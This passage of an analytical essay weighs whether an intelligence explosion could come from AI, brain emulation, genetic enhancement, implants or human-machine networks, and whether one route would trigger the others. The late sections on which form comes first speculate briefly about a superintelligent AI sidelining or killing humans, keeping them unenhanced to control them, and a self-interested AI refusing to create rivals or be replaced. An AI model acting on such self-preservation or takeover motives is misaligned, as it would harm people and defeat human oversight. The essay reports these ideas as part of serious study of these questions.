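3. Progress depends mainly on thinking, and not on slow experiments or scarce materials.
4. Computer hardware keeps improving.

If all four were necessary, and each had an 80% chance of being true given that the others were, the chance that all of them were true would be 41%. An explosion could be no more likely than that, however many routes there were.

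Three of Vinge's four routes needed better hardware, and he described how all three might fail together. At a workshop in 1992, some researchers thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the power of a human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, so computers might have only a ten-billionth of the brain's power. If computing power doubled every two years, closing a thousandfold gap would take 20 years, and closing a ten-billionfold gap would take about 66. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, hardware might stop improving before any machine became intelligent.

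Of the four conditions, hardware now looks the least likely to be an obstacle, since Forethought argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on existing chips. Better hardware still matters a great deal for brain emulation, especially if a working copy has to track chemicals inside each cell.

The first condition, that intelligence can go far beyond ours, is difficult to test because people have never met anything much more intelligent than themselves. The technology writer Kevin Kelly asked in 2017 what evidence there was that humans are not already at the maximum. Chalmers, replying to commentaries on his article about the singularity, wrote that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities. One of his critics, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, agreed that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation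 were also the most possible. Their argument is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much.

Chalmers adds that minds near the limit could still become much faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. But the project spent most of its money on plants for producing uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have built in a second.

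### Diminishing returns

The condition that each gain makes the next one achievable has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that the claim of sustained growth is extraordinary and needs unusually strong evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. He cites a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026, whereas forecasters now expect the population to stop growing during this century or soon after.

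Thorstad's central argument is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad says that AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones, because it comes from the problems themselves.

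Thorstad is probably right that research productivity declines, but this doesn't rule out an explosion, because r can be above 1 even when each doubling of capability takes more research than the last. He uses chips as an example of the decline, yet their record gives an r of nearly 5.

Thorstad has a better reason to doubt that the chip record favours an explosion. He argues that more computing power may bring only a little more intelligence. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

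These comparisons depend heavily on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent in their games, whatever their level. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Research output is the measure that matters for an explosion, and extra chips could raise it by running more AI researchers, even if none of them became smarter.

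Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence*, which puts the matter in a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. In one illustration, Bostrom supposes that a system's capability has been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. If the system then supplies the effort itself, its capability becomes infinite after a year and a half. Thorstad replies that the effort behind past progress in hardware was far from constant. This is a serious problem for the illustration, because Bostrom's formula gives exponential growth at best unless recalcitrance falls.

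Although Thorstad writes only about AI, his argument applies at least as strongly to other routes. The decline in new drugs per dollar counts against the hope of a series of ever better drugs for the brain. He accepts that researchers might quickly improve the first brain emulations, for instance by simplifying the simulated neurons, but notes that even Bostrom expected diminishing returns soon afterwards.

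His case is strongest against an explosion that carries machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Most of what he says is consistent with an acceleration that fades after three or four doublings, which could still change the world a great deal.

### Bottlenecks and experiments

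A process can also slow down because one part of it doesn't speed up, as when faster designers have to wait for a chip factory. Thorstad argues that a single such bottleneck could delay the whole loop.

Having several routes helps more with bottlenecks than with diminishing returns, because many bottlenecks affect only one route. A shortage of chip factories doesn't stop anyone from improving software, and a shortage of electron microscopes doesn't hold up embryo selection. Designers might also find a way around a bottleneck. For example, AI researchers might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments.

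The need for experiments is harder to avoid because it affects every route to some extent. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the data needed don't exist yet. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so someone still has to check it against reality.

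Kelly's objection is strongest against the biological routes, where a trial may have to wait for a child to grow up. It also applies to emulation until researchers know how to build a working copy. It is much weaker for AI software because the experiments are computer programs, which run faster with better chips and more efficient code. Even so, they can take months and use a great many chips.

Some people who expect an explosion reply that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had reached their limit just when the world had hired all the good researchers it could. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that this might not be a coincidence, because if laboratories spend money on whichever is scarcer, researchers or experiments, both will run short at about the same time. A sudden supply of AI researchers would then relieve only the shortage of researchers. The blog presents this as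 an important obstacle to an explosion lasting days or weeks, but not to a thousandfold rise in intelligence over a century.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kelly denies that intelligence is a single quantity, whereas all of these arguments treat it as something that can go up or down. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus from least to most intelligent. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He thinks engineers have to make trade-offs, so no mind could be better than specialised minds at everything. He expects "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", in which many new kinds of thinking appear.

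In his commentary on Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the related worry that any measure of intelligence people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a huge rise in it would still matter.

A more direct answer is that a runaway doesn't need general intelligence. The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, follows Chalmers in arguing that it needs only an ability that can amplify itself and that tends to come with other practically important abilities. Skill at AI research might be one. A system that kept getting better at designing AI would be in a feedback loop even if it never learned unrelated skills, and it might be able to design specialised systems for tasks it couldn't do itself.

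Kelly's view therefore challenges the idea of superintelligence more than the idea of a runaway. It also adds to the doubt that a runaway in programming would spread to other abilities. But his expectation that AI would consist mostly of narrow tools has not held up well, since a single language model can now do many unrelated kinds of work.

### A superhuman mind without a runaway

Even a clearly superhuman mind might not start an explosion. Danaher treated the arrival of greater-than-human AI and the explosion as separate claims. He put the chance of greater-than-human AI at about 75%, but said he could not estimate the chance of an explosion.

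Suppose that each of four independent routes has a 60% chance of producing a superhuman mind, and that each such mind has a 50% chance of starting a runaway. The chance of at least one superhuman mind is 97%, but the chance of a runaway is only 76%, and it could be much lower if the same obstacle could stop all the minds from running away. Vinge's lists therefore support confidence in a superhuman mind more than in a runaway.

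Hanson quotes a passage in which Miller argues that an AI only slightly brighter than the mathematician John von Neumann would have almost no chance of out-inventing the rest of humanity, which would be innovating too. Miller compares it to the James Bond villains who invent new weapons on private islands with a handful of followers. In reality, such a team would have almost no chance of out-inventing all the other weapons developers in the world. This is an argument against one machine pulling ahead within days. It is weaker if millions of copies are running, or if the AI's improvements add to everyone else's instead of competing with them.

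During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people. This prompted Chalmers to write a version of Good's argument, perhaps a parody, that replaces the ultraintelligent machine with a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

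Nobody expects an explosion in teaching ability, although schools have been training teachers for a long time. Chalmers gives several possible reasons. People may be unable to train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the human brain may limit how much anyone can learn. He says defenders of the argument for an intelligence explosion can claim that AI design differs in these respects.

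The parody works well against the routes that keep the human brain much as it is. Better search engines, implants and ways of running a meeting may all help people invent further improvements, but good teaching does too, and it has not led to an explosion. The parody is less effective against AI and genetic engineering, which could change the capacity of the mind itself. It also shows that feedback loops are easy to find, since almost anything that helps people think can help them improve it. A long list of loops is therefore weak evidence that any of them will lead to an explosion.

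Chalmers agrees that the answer may depend entirely on what he calls the proportionality thesis. Roughly, this is the claim that if one designer is more intelligent than another by a certain amount, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by at least as much. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for superintelligence, because nobody understands the range of possible minds well enough to give one. The thesis could also be true for some routes and false for others.

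Slow rounds of improvement can prevent a runaway even when each gain is bigger than the last. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, however quickly the gains increase, growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the rounds get shorter, with their length approaching zero. An explosion in the ordinary sense doesn't have to become infinite, but slow rounds can still make it unimpressive. If enhanced people raised the ability of each new generation by 5%, then 10%, 20% and 40%, and each generation took 25 years, ability would not quite have doubled after a century.

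### The six cases compared

The routes differ most in how long a round of improvement takes and in how much of the loop already works:

| Route | What improves | What feeds back | Slowest step | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Better AI does more of the research on the next AI | Large experiments and training runs, which can take months | METR found progress at Anthropic 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI; people still set the priorities |
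| AI chips | The number, speed and efficiency of chips | More AI researchers design and build the next chips | Building and refitting factories, which takes months to years | Output of AI chips doubles about every year, mostly because of investment and not AI |
| Brain emulation | The cost, speed and perhaps quality of copied minds | Copies work on better or cheaper copies | Scanning a brain and learning how its parts behave | Wiring maps of a worm and a fly; no human emulation |
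| Genes and drugs | Inherited ability or the chemistry of the brain | Enhanced researchers find better enhancements | About 25 years for a selected child to begin research; long trials for adults | Small predicted gains from embryo selection; none measured in the children |
| Brain implants | The connection between brain and computer | Engineers with implants design better ones | Surgery, trials and the brain's own processing | Restored speech at about a third of normal speed |
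| Networks of people and machines | How people and machines share information and divide up work | A better network finds better ways to organise itself | Human reading and approval | No agreed test for a superhuman network, and none identified |

AI software is the only route where anyone has measured the technology speeding up research into itself. The evidence covers one company for about a year, and it doesn't show that the speed-up will continue. On the other five routes, this feedback is either missing or too weak to detect.

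The six rows also represent fewer than six independent chances. Better software and better chips would multiply each other's effects in a single AI industry. If implants connect people to AI, or networks rely more on it, most of the improvement is in the AI. Emulation needs some of the same hardware, plus a great deal of neuroscience. Biology is the most independent route, but also one of the slowest.

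Suppose, again for illustration, that AI has a 40% chance of starting an explosion this century, and that emulation, biology and human networks each have an independent 3% chance. The chance that at least one of them starts an explosion is then about 45%. With figures like these, the other routes together add only five percentage points, while lowering the estimate for AI from 40% to 20% would reduce the total by about 18 points.

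## How one form could bring about the others

If AI is by far the likeliest route to a first intelligence explosion, the other routes matter mostly for what might happen afterwards. The follow-on claim is that once one form of explosion occurs, the others soon follow. For example, a superintelligent AI might work out how to copy a brain, which genes to edit and how to build a better implant. Uploaded and enhanced people could then start explosions of their own.

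### Who makes the claim

None of the best-known transhumanist writers seems to have stated this claim outright. Several have come close, and Bostrom has come closest.

In *Practicalities and the Transhumanist Program*, a draft for the movement's FAQ, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a wide range of special applications "should swiftly follow" the arrival of both superintelligence and nanotechnology. He thought the two technologies would make it possible to upload brains, revive frozen bodies and control moods. When he posted the draft to a mailing list, he said he was not satisfied with this answer. The current FAQ, *What is Transhumanism?*, states the claim more firmly, changing "should" to "will" and calling the range "very wide", but the passage doesn't explain why the applications would follow swiftly.

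In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), written five years before his book of that name, Bostrom dropped the condition about nanotechnology. He wrote that a superintelligence could quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies, including human enhancement and uploading. This is the plainest statement that an AI explosion would supply what the other routes need. But it covers only AI's effect on the other routes, and it predicts new technologies rather than new explosions.

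When Vinge asked what would happen if most of the approaches succeeded, he compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of complex new life forms about half a billion years ago. He thought the new era might bring as much variety within decades. He wondered whether the first new kind of mind might block the others, and he did not say that it would produce them.

The most general statement that one form could lead to the others is in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace's notes on Bostrom's book for an online reading group. Grace describes his distinction between a mind that is faster than ours, one made of many cooperating minds, and one that thinks better. She writes that "ultimately they could all lead to one another", since each could eventually do the work needed to create the other two. However, these are kinds of ability rather than routes to it, and "ultimately"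 could mean after a very long time. A book review on the website Fourmilab discusses routes, including embryo selection, but says only that progress in one may advance others.

The claim that one explosion would bring about the others therefore goes further than any of these statements. A defender would have to show that the first explosion would speed up work on the other routes, that results would come soon, and that each route would then lead to its own explosion. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the speed-up, but none of these writers argues that several separate explosions would follow.

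### More's three kinds of singularity

Max More, one of the founders of modern transhumanism, described three kinds of singularity in an exchange with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002):

1. **A wall.** Change becomes so fast and deep that people can say nothing useful about what lies beyond a certain point.
2. **An AI singularity.** Superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and leaves people behind. More associates this version with the roboticist Hans Moravec.
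3. **A surge.** Many technologies transform human life within a historically short period, but without a sudden break.

The claim that one form would bring about the others fits the AI singularity best. More mentions "happier versions" in which the AIs raise humans to their own level by uploading them. In those versions, an explosion in AI leads to uploading because the AIs choose to help. In the less happy versions, people have no guaranteed place, and the AIs might know how to upload them but never do it.

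More himself expected a surge. He thought it more likely to come from networks of people and computers, or from close connections between the two, than from a single self-improving AI, and he expected biology to help in the early stages. Different people might be at different stages at the same time, and he guessed that very long lives would arrive before superintelligence. In a surge, no single form has to bring about the others, because they advance together and progress in each helps the others.

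So far, events have looked more like the AI singularity than the surge, since AI has advanced much further than implants and genetic enhancement. But More also pointed out that practice tends to lag behind technology. Businesses used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became clear in the mid-1990s. A superintelligent AI might therefore invent a good brain implant long before many people had one.

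### How one route can help another

The simplest way for one form to bring about the others is by supplying research labour. If a company can run a million AI systems that do everything a scientist does at a desk, it can put some of them to work on brain emulation or genetics. The systems would need general ability, because one that was superhuman only at programming would help greatly with the software for tracing neurons but much less with the biology.

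Routes can also share inputs. Cheaper chips make it easier to train AI, run an emulation, decode signals from an implant and analyse genomes. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom based his forecast for AI partly on the growth of computing power and partly on progress in understanding the brain, both of which emulation also needs. If AI and emulation arrived within a few years of each other, cheaper chips might have made both possible without either leading to the other.

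When two forms need the same chips, one can also delay the other. A chip running an emulated brain can't train an AI at the same time. If AI earned more per chip, companies would use their chips for AI, and emulation would have to wait until there were more chips than AI could profitably use.

Finally, people can apply knowledge from one route to another. If neuroscientists discovered how a brain learns from a single example, programmers could try the same method in an AI system within days. Copying an idea takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the idea is useful in its new setting. A better way to filter text for a language model, for instance, would not help an embryologist.

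The forms are already connected to some extent, because they share inputs and researchers copy ideas from one to another. An explosion in AI would mainly increase the supply of research labour, so whether it would bring about the other forms depends on how much that labour could achieve in other fields.

### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in detail that AI will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as a century would bring at the recent rate. To show how fast that is, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. People would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

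Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. The number of AI researchers that companies could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. The computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and more efficient models let each chip do about ten times as much.
3. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort will therefore grow far faster than it does now.
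4. A century of progress in a decade needs total effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years. Even if growth in AI slowed a good deal, they expect a ten-million-fold rise.

A tenfold rise would not be enough, partly because ideas get harder to find. A physicist in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a flake of graphene on a surface with a few wires attached. Some years later, a publishable experiment might need two sheets with a layer of another material between them, all perfectly clean. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the progress.

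The first three steps treat research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the effort needed by ten and round the total up to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the rise they expect. But the factor of ten is a guess. A field that can't progress without a ten-year experiment will still need ten years, however much thinking is added.

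MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields. A century's worth of progress could fit into a decade even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. This defends their conclusion well, but it weakens the claim that an AI explosion would bring about the other forms. Genetic enhancement, drugs and implants depend heavily on medicine, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less explosive progress in drug development. The world could get its century of technology without an explosion in any form except AI.

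They also argue that AI would speed up experimental fields. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments. At first they could direct human technicians in many laboratories at once, and later use robots. These methods help a lot when a slow job can be split into many small ones, but much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last or when researchers have to wait for something to grow.

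### From AI to brain emulation

Brain mapping is the best current example of one route helping another. AI tracing tools have already removed much of the work of checking brain maps by hand, and this took only ordinary progress in AI, not an intelligence explosion.

As AI removes the tracing bottleneck, imaging becomes a larger part of the problem. By the figures in the section on emulation, 1,600 fast light microscopes would need ten years to scan a human brain, if their optics could be made sharp enough. The work can be divided among more machines, so 16,000 microscopes could do it in one year, at a cost of $2.8–4 billion for the microscopes alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to lead eventually to an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories and more robots without much human labour. Those 16,000 microscopes would be a small fraction of what such an economy could produce.

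Learning how living synapses behave would probably take longest. To find out how a synapse changes over a year, researchers have to watch it for a year, even if they watch thousands at once and an AI chooses the most informative ones. A few rounds of experiments might be enough if synapses follow simple rules, but if each round raises new questions, the work could take decades even with unlimited AI researchers.

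A working emulation could then help the other routes. Scientists could test a drug on a copied brain and restore the saved version if the drug did harm. Pearce's biohackers could use the same method to check a genetic change before they made it. But to predict a drug's effects, an emulation would probably have to include the chemicals in each part of a cell, which would take far more computing power than the simplest kind of emulation. A brain emulation also wouldn't show whether a drug damages the liver.

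### From AI to genes and drugs

AI has already done some work in biology that would have been impractical without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that researchers have used to predict more than 200 million protein structures. By some estimates, determining them all by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. AlphaFold could learn the task because biologists had spent decades determining and publishing the structures of other proteins.

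Intelligence is a much harder problem because no comparable collection of data exists. In 2025 DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one letter would affect the activity of genes there. A tool like this could help identify which variants affect intelligence. Gene editing requires that knowledge, but embryo selection does not. DeepMind cautioned that such predictions don't fully explain how variants lead to complex traits. To learn which combinations of variants make people better at research, an AI would still need data on people, and no living person has the most extreme combinations.

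It can also be hard to tell how much AI contributed to a discovery. Suppose a company credits its model with finding a new enzyme, a protein that drives chemical reactions in cells, but a laboratory had already studied the enzyme for years and given the model its results. The model might have sped up only the last part of the project, which could still be valuable but would be weak evidence that AI can make biological discoveries quickly from the beginning.

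Even with complete genetic knowledge, people would have to wait for enhanced children to grow up. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that inherited genetic enhancement would take at least 40 or 50 years to produce a significant number of enhanced adults. He thought it unlikely ever to have a large impact on the world, because AI, uploading or gene therapy for adults would probably overtake it first. For this route, his view is nearly the opposite of the claim that one form would bring about the others, though he is the writer who came nearest to making that claim.

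Drugs and gene therapy for adults avoid the wait, so AI could help with them sooner. Even if an AI designed a promising drug in an afternoon, volunteers would still have to take it, some of them for years, to find out whether it was safe. Bostrom noted that biotechnology usually takes ten years to go from proof of concept to commercial product.

### From AI to implants and networks

Brain implants already use AI. The man with ALS, for example, could not have spoken through his implant without AI to decode the signals. Better decoding software can improve an existing implant without further surgery.

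Implant hardware will change more slowly than software, because new electrodes need animal tests, operations on volunteers and years of observation to see whether they keep working. AI also can't make a person decide faster just by improving the connection between brain and computer. An explosion in AI might quickly produce excellent implants for people who can't speak, but those implants would not bring about anything close to an intelligence explosion among the people who have them.

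Networks of people and computers could change sooner than any of the biological routes, because companies can add AI agents to them very quickly. But the network would become more intelligent mainly because the agents did, so it would be hard to say whether this was a second explosion or the same one.

### Nanotechnology as a shared tool

Transhumanists often expected nanotechnology to connect the routes. They used the word more narrowly than people do today, to mean building with devices like the assembler proposed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. An assembler's tiny computer-controlled arms would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place to build an object piece by piece. Assemblers could also build more assemblers. Ribosomes in living cells do something comparable when they follow genetic instructions to put proteins together.

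Bostrom explained how this technology would help with almost everything else on the transhumanist list:

| Route | What nanotechnology would add |
|---|---|
| AI and its chips | Compact computers that perform at least 10^21 operations per second |
| Brain emulation | A machine that takes a brain apart and records where every atom was |
| Biological enhancement | Machines that enter cells and repair them |
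| Factories of all kinds | Production systems that double in size within hours |

By the roadmap's figures, one of these computers could run about a thousand simple emulations. Nanotechnology would also shorten many of the delays that superintelligence alone could not, which may be why Bostrom required both for applications to follow "swiftly".

Nobody has built an assembler. In 2003 Bostrom reported a common guess of 2018, give or take a decade. He described the main difficulty as a bootstrap problem, because the best tool for building an assembler would be another assembler. He listed three possible ways to make the first one:

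- microscopes with probes fine enough to move single atoms
- chemicals that assemble themselves into machine parts
- ribosomes that make more versatile machines out of proteins

An AI could design the parts of the first molecular assembler, but someone would have to make each part, see how it failed and try again. Once that assembler existed, Bostrom wrote, the speed of progress would depend on how fast people could produce designs. A superintelligent AI would have its greatest advantage in design, but only if it got past the bootstrap problem of building the first assembler without already having one.

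The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that an assembler could work. He argued in 2001 that its fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs hold molecules and don't need separate fingers for each atom. They did not resolve the dispute, and showing that physics allows an assembler would not show how hard it would be to build.

*Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes how AI might use biology to reach nanotechnology. A machine intelligence could solve the protein folding problem, which is how a protein's chemical sequence determines its shape, and then build tiny computers. AI systems such as AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but no such computers have followed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since AlphaFold was not designed to build anything and is not a superintelligence,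 but it does show that solving a famous problem on a computer can leave most of the engineering still to do.

The claim that one form would bring about the others may depend less on nanotechnology than transhumanists used to think. In a 1998 essay also titled *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom wrote that uploading would probably require mature nanotechnology, but researchers now plan to scan brains with electron microscopes or ordinary light microscopes. Kurzweil's version of the merger still requires nanotechnology, because it involves tiny robots working inside a living brain.

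### From brain science to AI

Work on brain emulation could also help AI, possibly before anyone had emulated a person. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom wrote that this work would probably advance neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Researchers might be able to build a useful AI from a few general principles, such as what determines which connections between neurons strengthen, without getting right the many details that emulating a person requires.

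AI developers could still learn a lot from brains. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a very rough estimate that language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. If neuroscientists found out how the brain learns with so much less, and programmers could copy the method, AI might improve a great deal on existing chips. The discovery would be slow, but applying it to AI would be very quick, because a new training method needs no surgery or clinical trials.

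Kurzweil expected a lot from this link. In his exchange with More, he claimed that researchers had already reverse-engineered at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he predicted that they would finish by 2029. With three years to go, the only complete wiring maps are of much smaller brains, and researchers can't yet fully explain how even a worm's nervous system works. AI learned to write and program without that knowledge. Its designers borrowed the loose idea of a network of neurons from biology decades ago, but most of the later progress came from engineering, data and computing power.

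AI may therefore reach superintelligence before brain science can contribute much more to it. Emulation could also help if companies hired copied scientists to do AI research. But that would matter only if emulation worked while AI research still needed human researchers, which is very unlikely given the present state of brain mapping.

### From enhanced people to AI

In the same 2014 article, Bostrom called biological enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. People would first become more intelligent and wiser, then use their improved abilities to build the machines. He expected enhancement to bring machine superintelligence sooner, but he did not think it would let people keep up with the machines, because computers have much higher physical limits than brains.

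The size of this effect depends on how productive the enhanced people would be. If they made up 1% of all AI researchers and each did twice as much useful work as an ordinary colleague, total output would rise by 1%. If each did 100 times as much, it would roughly double. The second case is conceivable, since MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. But a gain of a few IQ points from embryo selection would produce very few people like that.

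Timing is again the main difficulty. A child born from an embryo selected today would start work at an AI laboratory in about 2050. If AI could do all AI research by then, the child would be too late to help. Adults with better drugs or implants could contribute sooner, but nobody has yet shown that either makes a healthy researcher much more productive. The people who have gained most are those who use AI, which requires no change to their brains.

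Pearce expects genetically enhanced people to also use brain chips, nanotechnology, links to computers and carefully designed drugs. If one person used all of these, it would make little sense to ask which explosion had followed which, because there would be a single process in which people improved themselves by whatever means worked best at the time.

### A timeline with research ten times faster

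Suppose that an explosion in AI suddenly makes all desk research ten times faster, including theory, design, programming and data analysis. Medical trials, brain scanning and growing up take as long as before. The table shows five projects that start on the same day. The lengths are invented for illustration:

| Project | Research before | Research now | Steps that take as long as before | Total before | Total now |
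|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better AI model | 3 years | 3.6 months | 3 months of training | 3.3 years | 6.6 months |
| A brain implant for healthy people | 10 years | 1 year | 6 years of trials | 16 years | 7 years |
| A drug that improves thinking | 10 years | 1 year | 8 years of trials | 18 years | 9 years |
| A human brain emulation | 30 years | 3 years | 10 years of scanning and experiments | 40 years | 13 years |
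| Adults born from repeated embryo selection | 20 years | 2 years | 25 years of growing up | 45 years | 27 years |

All five projects finish sooner, but by very different amounts. The AI model arrives about six times as fast as it otherwise would have, the implant a little over twice as fast, and the enhanced adults less than twice as fast. If each later AI model also took 6.6 months, AI would go through about a dozen generations before the first implant was ready and almost 50 before the first enhanced adult started work.

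Speeding up the research further would hardly help, because even if it took no time, the implant would still need six years and the enhanced adults 25. Bringing the other forms much closer to the AI explosion would require shortening the fixed steps.

Some of those steps would be easier to shorten than others. Governments and companies developed and authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year by running stages at the same time and accepting large financial risks. They might do the same for a drug that made people much more intelligent, although healthy users would have less reason to accept unknown side effects than people facing a pandemic. More microscopes would shorten the scanning, but nobody knows how to shorten childhood without fundamentally changing human beings.

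The timeline covers only the first product of each route. For an explosion, each later round would have to take less time than the one before. A second implant would need another trial, so it might arrive in year 14, and a third in year 21. A second generation of enhanced adults would start work in year 54. Both routes would keep producing improvements, but at a steady pace.

Once a brain has been emulated on a computer, researchers can improve the copy without scanning anyone again, and they can run many of their experiments on chips. An improvement that used to take three years could then take less than four months, and the next might take even less if the copies helped with the work. Of the routes that start outside AI, emulation is therefore the most likely to cause a runaway of its own. In this example, that runaway would begin 13 years after the AI explosion, when AI had already been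 through more than 20 generations.

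## Which form comes first, and whether it leaves room for the rest

A superintelligent AI might know how to emulate a brain or redesign a genome but never do either. It might treat uploaded or enhanced people as rivals or have no use for them, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to enhance. Laws and customs could also hold back a route that was technically ready.

### Vinge's Cambrian comparison

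Vinge used to compare the singularity to the rise of humans among animals, but by 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a closer match. He asked whether "first-movers" would stop some possible kinds of mind from ever existing.

The two comparisons suggest opposite answers. Humans took over much of the land that other large animals needed, and no second species has built a civilisation beside ours. In the Cambrian, many new kinds of animal lived at the same time because they fed and moved in different ways. But a superintelligent mind, unlike any Cambrian animal, could foresee that other kinds of mind would compete with its descendants and could act on this, so the Cambrian is a poor guide to whether the first new minds would tolerate others.

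Vinge gave some reasons for hope. He pointed out that people and their early enhancements are first movers too, and may be able to influence what comes next. He also suggested that machines might always lack something that living things have. Even if they didn't, he thought machines should welcome the presence of ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to any kind of being and humans are "the all-purpose backup".

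The backup argument gives machines a reason to keep people alive but no reason to improve them. If a machine valued humans as insurance, it might prefer them unenhanced, because they would be easier to control and closer to the original it wanted to preserve. In that case, people would survive the AI explosion, but no other explosion would follow.

### Several singularities at once

In 2012 the blogger Rick Searle asked on Utopia or Dystopia whether different technologies might produce several singularities at about the same time. He was deeply sceptical that there would be even one, and called the idea a flight of fancy, but he reasoned that countries might pursue different technologies because they differ in what they permit and need. He thought China had fewer qualms about genetic research on intelligence than Europe or the United States, where memories of eugenics and religious beliefs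 about embryos hindered it. Countries with looser rules on drug testing might lead in developing drugs for the brain. Japan might build robots because it was short of workers, and the United States might develop implants for its wounded veterans.

In this scenario, several forms appear without any of them causing the others. But Searle also saw how a small lead could shut out the other routes. If a country makes a breakthrough in AI while its laws still forbid genetic enhancement, and lifts the ban five years later, the first enhanced children will start work about 30 years after the breakthrough. Investors who expect AI to have done most of the useful research by then will put their money into AI, so the genetic route could fail without anyone suppressing it.

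Searle also suggested that the new minds might refuse to create rivals. He doubted that superintelligent humans would work on an AI that made them obsolete, or that intelligent digital machines would build their own replacements. He imagined a kind of strike that would end the singularity.

If this reasoning is right, the first explosion is at risk as well as later ones, because every round of self-improvement replaces the mind that carries it out. An AI could accept being replaced if it was confident that its successor would share its goals. It could be much less confident about uploaded or enhanced people, who would have goals of their own. A self-interested AI would therefore have more reason to continue its own explosion than to start another among humans.

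Searle had also come across the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that there might be two singularities in quick succession. The New Atlantis (2009) reported the talk. Ordinary digital AIs would come first and soon do things that people could not understand. Perhaps a few hours later, they would create AIs that ran on quantum computers, and the digital AIs would not understand those. A quantum computer uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations, such as finding the factors of a large number, far faster than an ordinary computer can.

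A few hours is hard to believe, since someone would have to build the quantum computers. It is also unclear whether they would make a mind more intelligent, because their known uses are few and specialised. In a 1998 exchange with Hanson, Nielsen argued that no ordinary computer could simulate even a modest quantum computer, but he agreed that this was different from being unable to foresee anything beyond a singularity. His second singularity would still be an explosion in AI, caused by better hardware, and would not bring one about in people or emulations.

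### Whether competition would keep the other routes open

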